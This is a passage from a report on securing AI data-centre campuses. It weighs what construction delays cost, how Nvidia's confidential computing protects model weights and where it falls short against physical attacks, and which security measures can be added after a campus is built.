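- cable routes that leave the room at a single point

The developer could then put off buying the shielding and doors and hiring the extra guards. If the final standard required a separate room instead of a separate rack, the space would already be there.

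Governments could also make early security more attractive. Thiergart suggested offering cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, to companies that reach a certain security level. If an exemption saved three months of waiting for permits, the developer could spend those three months on security and still open on time.

### What does a delay cost?

Suppose a campus costs $50 billion, slightly less than Meta has committed to its project in northern Louisiana. If financing costs 10 percent a year, including interest and the return investors expect, an idle campus costs its owner $5 billion a year. A three-month delay would cost about $1.25 billion.

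At the assumed rate of 10 percent, the $15 billion Abilene joint venture would lose about $4 million a day, which is consistent with Bentley's estimate.

However, the $417 million figure applies only once the owner has spent all $50 billion. AI chips are a large part of that cost and arrive late in construction. The table assumes that the buildings and power cost $15 billion and the chips $35 billion, and that the chips lose their value evenly over five years.

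| Monthly cost of a delay | Before the developer pays for the chips | After the chips arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of capital | $125 million | $417 million |
| Ageing of the chips | None | $583 million |
| Total | $125 million | $1 billion |

On these assumptions, a month's delay costs eight times as much once the chips have arrived. A developer that needs three months for inspections and repairs should therefore schedule them before delivery, when the delay would cost $375 million instead of $3 billion. This works only if the developer can also postpone paying for the chips, and some suppliers may refuse.

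On the same figures, spending $100 million today on a layout that would allow a later upgrade without a three-month shutdown pays off on average if the chance of needing the upgrade is more than about 3 percent. Upgrading one hall at a time would not reduce the total loss, but it would keep the rest of the campus running. With ten halls and three months for each, the last hall would wait more than two years for its upgrade to start.

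These sums leave out lost sales, penalties for late delivery and the harm of falling behind a competitor, all of which make delay more expensive. They also leave out the value of the security. If a three-month delay prevented the theft of a model that had cost billions to develop, it could easily be worth $375 million. Not every security measure causes a delay, because inspectors can do much of their work while builders are busy elsewhere.

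### Trusting the chips instead of the building

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is using it, even from the people who run the computer. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or crossing a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data to work on it. An AI company that trusted confidential computing could run its model in someone else's building without giving the owner a way to read the weights.

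Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how this works on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* adds some details about the keys. The main steps are:

1. **Identity.** During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a secret signing key into each chip. No software can read it.
2. **Secure start.** When the chip starts, it accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
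3. **Memory isolation.** The server's main processor, a suitable Intel or AMD model, creates a protected area of memory that the server's own operating system cannot read. The AI chip also blocks outsiders from its memory.
4. **A shared key.** Software in the protected area agrees on an encryption key with the AI chip.
5. **Attestation.** The AI chip and the main processor produce signed reports of what they are and what software they are running. A separate service compares these with a list of approved versions.
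6. **Release of the model.** If the reports match, the model's owner sends the key that decrypts the weights. Nvidia says that the model stays encrypted until then.

The hardware then encrypts the data passing between the main processor and the AI chip. It changes the encryption for every message, so that an eavesdropper cannot recognise a repeated message or send an old one again. Each message carries a code that reveals any alteration. Blackwell chips also encrypt the links from one AI chip to another, but the older Hopper chips do not.

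These protections also partly address the risk from BMCs, the small computers that manage servers. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia's chips block every path from a BMC to a customer's data and let it read only basic information about the chip's health. A compromised BMC could still do other damage, such as switching the server off.

Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production. It treats a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 main processors as a single security domain, whereas a domain in the earlier Blackwell generation covers up to eight AI chips. VentureBeat calls Vera Rubin NVL72 the first system to provide confidential computing across a whole rack. If that is correct, the GB200 racks at Abilene lack rack-wide protection, and Oracle could get it only by replacing them.

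On 21 October 2026 Nvidia also launched Confidential Bare Metal for AI developers that rent whole servers, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The developer runs and checks the servers itself and does not have to trust the company that provides them. This would suit a tenant in OpenAI's position. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that CoreWeave and Microsoft Azure are among the companies adopting Nvidia's confidential computing.

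The extra encryption slows the computers down. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same jobs on one server with the protections on and off. Running a finished model was about 1 to 3 percent slower with good settings and 30 to 40 percent slower with poor ones. Training on eight chips was 10 to 13 percent slower, because the chips exchange so much data. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, has an interest in a low figure. In Nvidia's own tests of a newer Blackwell chip, running a finished model was 1 to 7.5 percent slower.

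At a training campus, a 10 percent slowdown would waste $3.5 billion of computing over the life of the $35 billion of chips in the example above, more than a three-month shutdown would. The real loss could be higher, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they say is harder to protect efficiently. A company that only runs finished models would lose much less.

### Why the building still matters

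A chip's protections may fail if an attacker has physical access to the running server. Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia's design covers "basic" physical attacks, such as attaching a device to read the data on a connection, but not "sophisticated" ones. The SL5 draft's warning that chip makers do not design against physical attacks is therefore too broad in Nvidia's case.

In 2025 researchers published two basic but practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, on the main processors that Nvidia's system relies on. Both extract secrets from protected memory if the attacker has physical access to the server. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), fixing the weakness they share requires changing the processor's hardware, not just updating its software. Protections built into the chip cannot replace guards, because a closely guarded data centre is, according to the same paper, better protected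 against these attacks.

Designers of confidential computing systems often state openly that customers must trust the people with physical access to the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, explains that the customer still trusts whoever hosts the running machine not to attack it physically. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected software across many servers, says the customer also has to trust the party that "racks and cables the machine". On a new campus, that could be a contractor's crew during fit-out. So an AI company that relied on its chips for security would still need to know who installed them.

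Confidential computing also does little to keep a site running. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude attacks that cut a server's power or network connection. *EnclaveX* (2026), another design for protecting AI models, excludes them because anyone who controls the infrastructure can easily carry them out. The model would probably stay secret, since the chip destroys its keys when it resets, but the training job would stop. Shutting down a campus through its cooling system would not require breaking any encryption.

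Checking a whole rack is also harder than checking one chip. In a June conference talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed problems that the industry still had to solve. Different makers implement attestation inconsistently, and a system has to confirm that dozens of parts belong together, or an attacker might substitute one. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's system, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

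Future AI chips may depend less on the rest of the server for security. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to control their own memory isolation, so that a compromised main processor could not interfere with it. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that works this way. An owner could not add this isolation to existing chips.

Confidential computing is still worth using, especially for a tenant that does not control the building. It makes stealing weights harder for hackers, cloud administrators and anyone who has compromised a BMC, and a company can adopt it after the data centre is built. It is much weaker against a skilled intruder in the data hall, and it does not protect the power or cooling.

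### Which measures can wait?

The table sorts the main measures by how hard they are to add once a campus is running. Reasons without a cited source are inferred from the work involved.

| Measure | Can an owner add it later? | Source or reason |
|---|---|---|
| More guards, new badges, stricter vetting | Yes, while the site runs | The servers can keep working |
| Barriers against the cheapest physical attacks | Yes, while the site runs | Harris and Harris call them simple add-ons |
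| New passwords and closed accounts | Yes, usually one device at a time | Staff can keep the other devices running |
| Confidential computing on suitable chips | After a restart | The chip sets up its protections as it starts |
| Encrypted links between Hopper chips | Only with new chips | Nertney and Mandakolathur say Hopper lacks them |
| Shielded racks | With a shutdown of the racks or hall | Staff have to move the servers |
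| Continuous walls and double-door entrances | Probably with a shutdown of the hall | Dust and welding can damage live servers |
| Separate cooling for sensitive rooms | With a shutdown, unless there is enough spare cooling | Engineers have to disconnect and move pipes |
| Greater distance between ducts and servers | Only with major rebuilding | Harris and Harris call it a design-stage measure |
| A missing chain-of-custody record | No | Nobody can reliably reconstruct who held an item |
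| Checks on builders before they enter | No, once they have left | They have already had access |
| Secrecy of drawings that many firms hold | No | Any of the firms may have copied them |

An owner that cannot fill a gap in an item's custody record can sometimes remove the risk by replacing the item. It can swap a network switch for one with a complete record, but replacing a transformer is much harder because a new one can take more than two years to arrive. The owner should therefore be strictest about records for equipment that would be slow to replace, even if other equipment, such as servers, seems more sensitive.

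An AI company replaces its chips more often than its buildings, probably several times during the life of a data hall. Each replacement is an opportunity to buy better protections and start a new custody record. The work may also become less disruptive. Nvidia says that the trays in its Vera Rubin racks are 18 times faster to assemble and service than before, and that staff can maintain some of them with "zero downtime", according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. The owner could add the walls and shielding during a chip replacement, when the hall would be partly empty anyway.

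But replacing the chips would not reveal what crews had left inside the walls years earlier. If nobody inspected a wall before crews closed it, the owner may later have to choose between opening it and trusting that it is safe.
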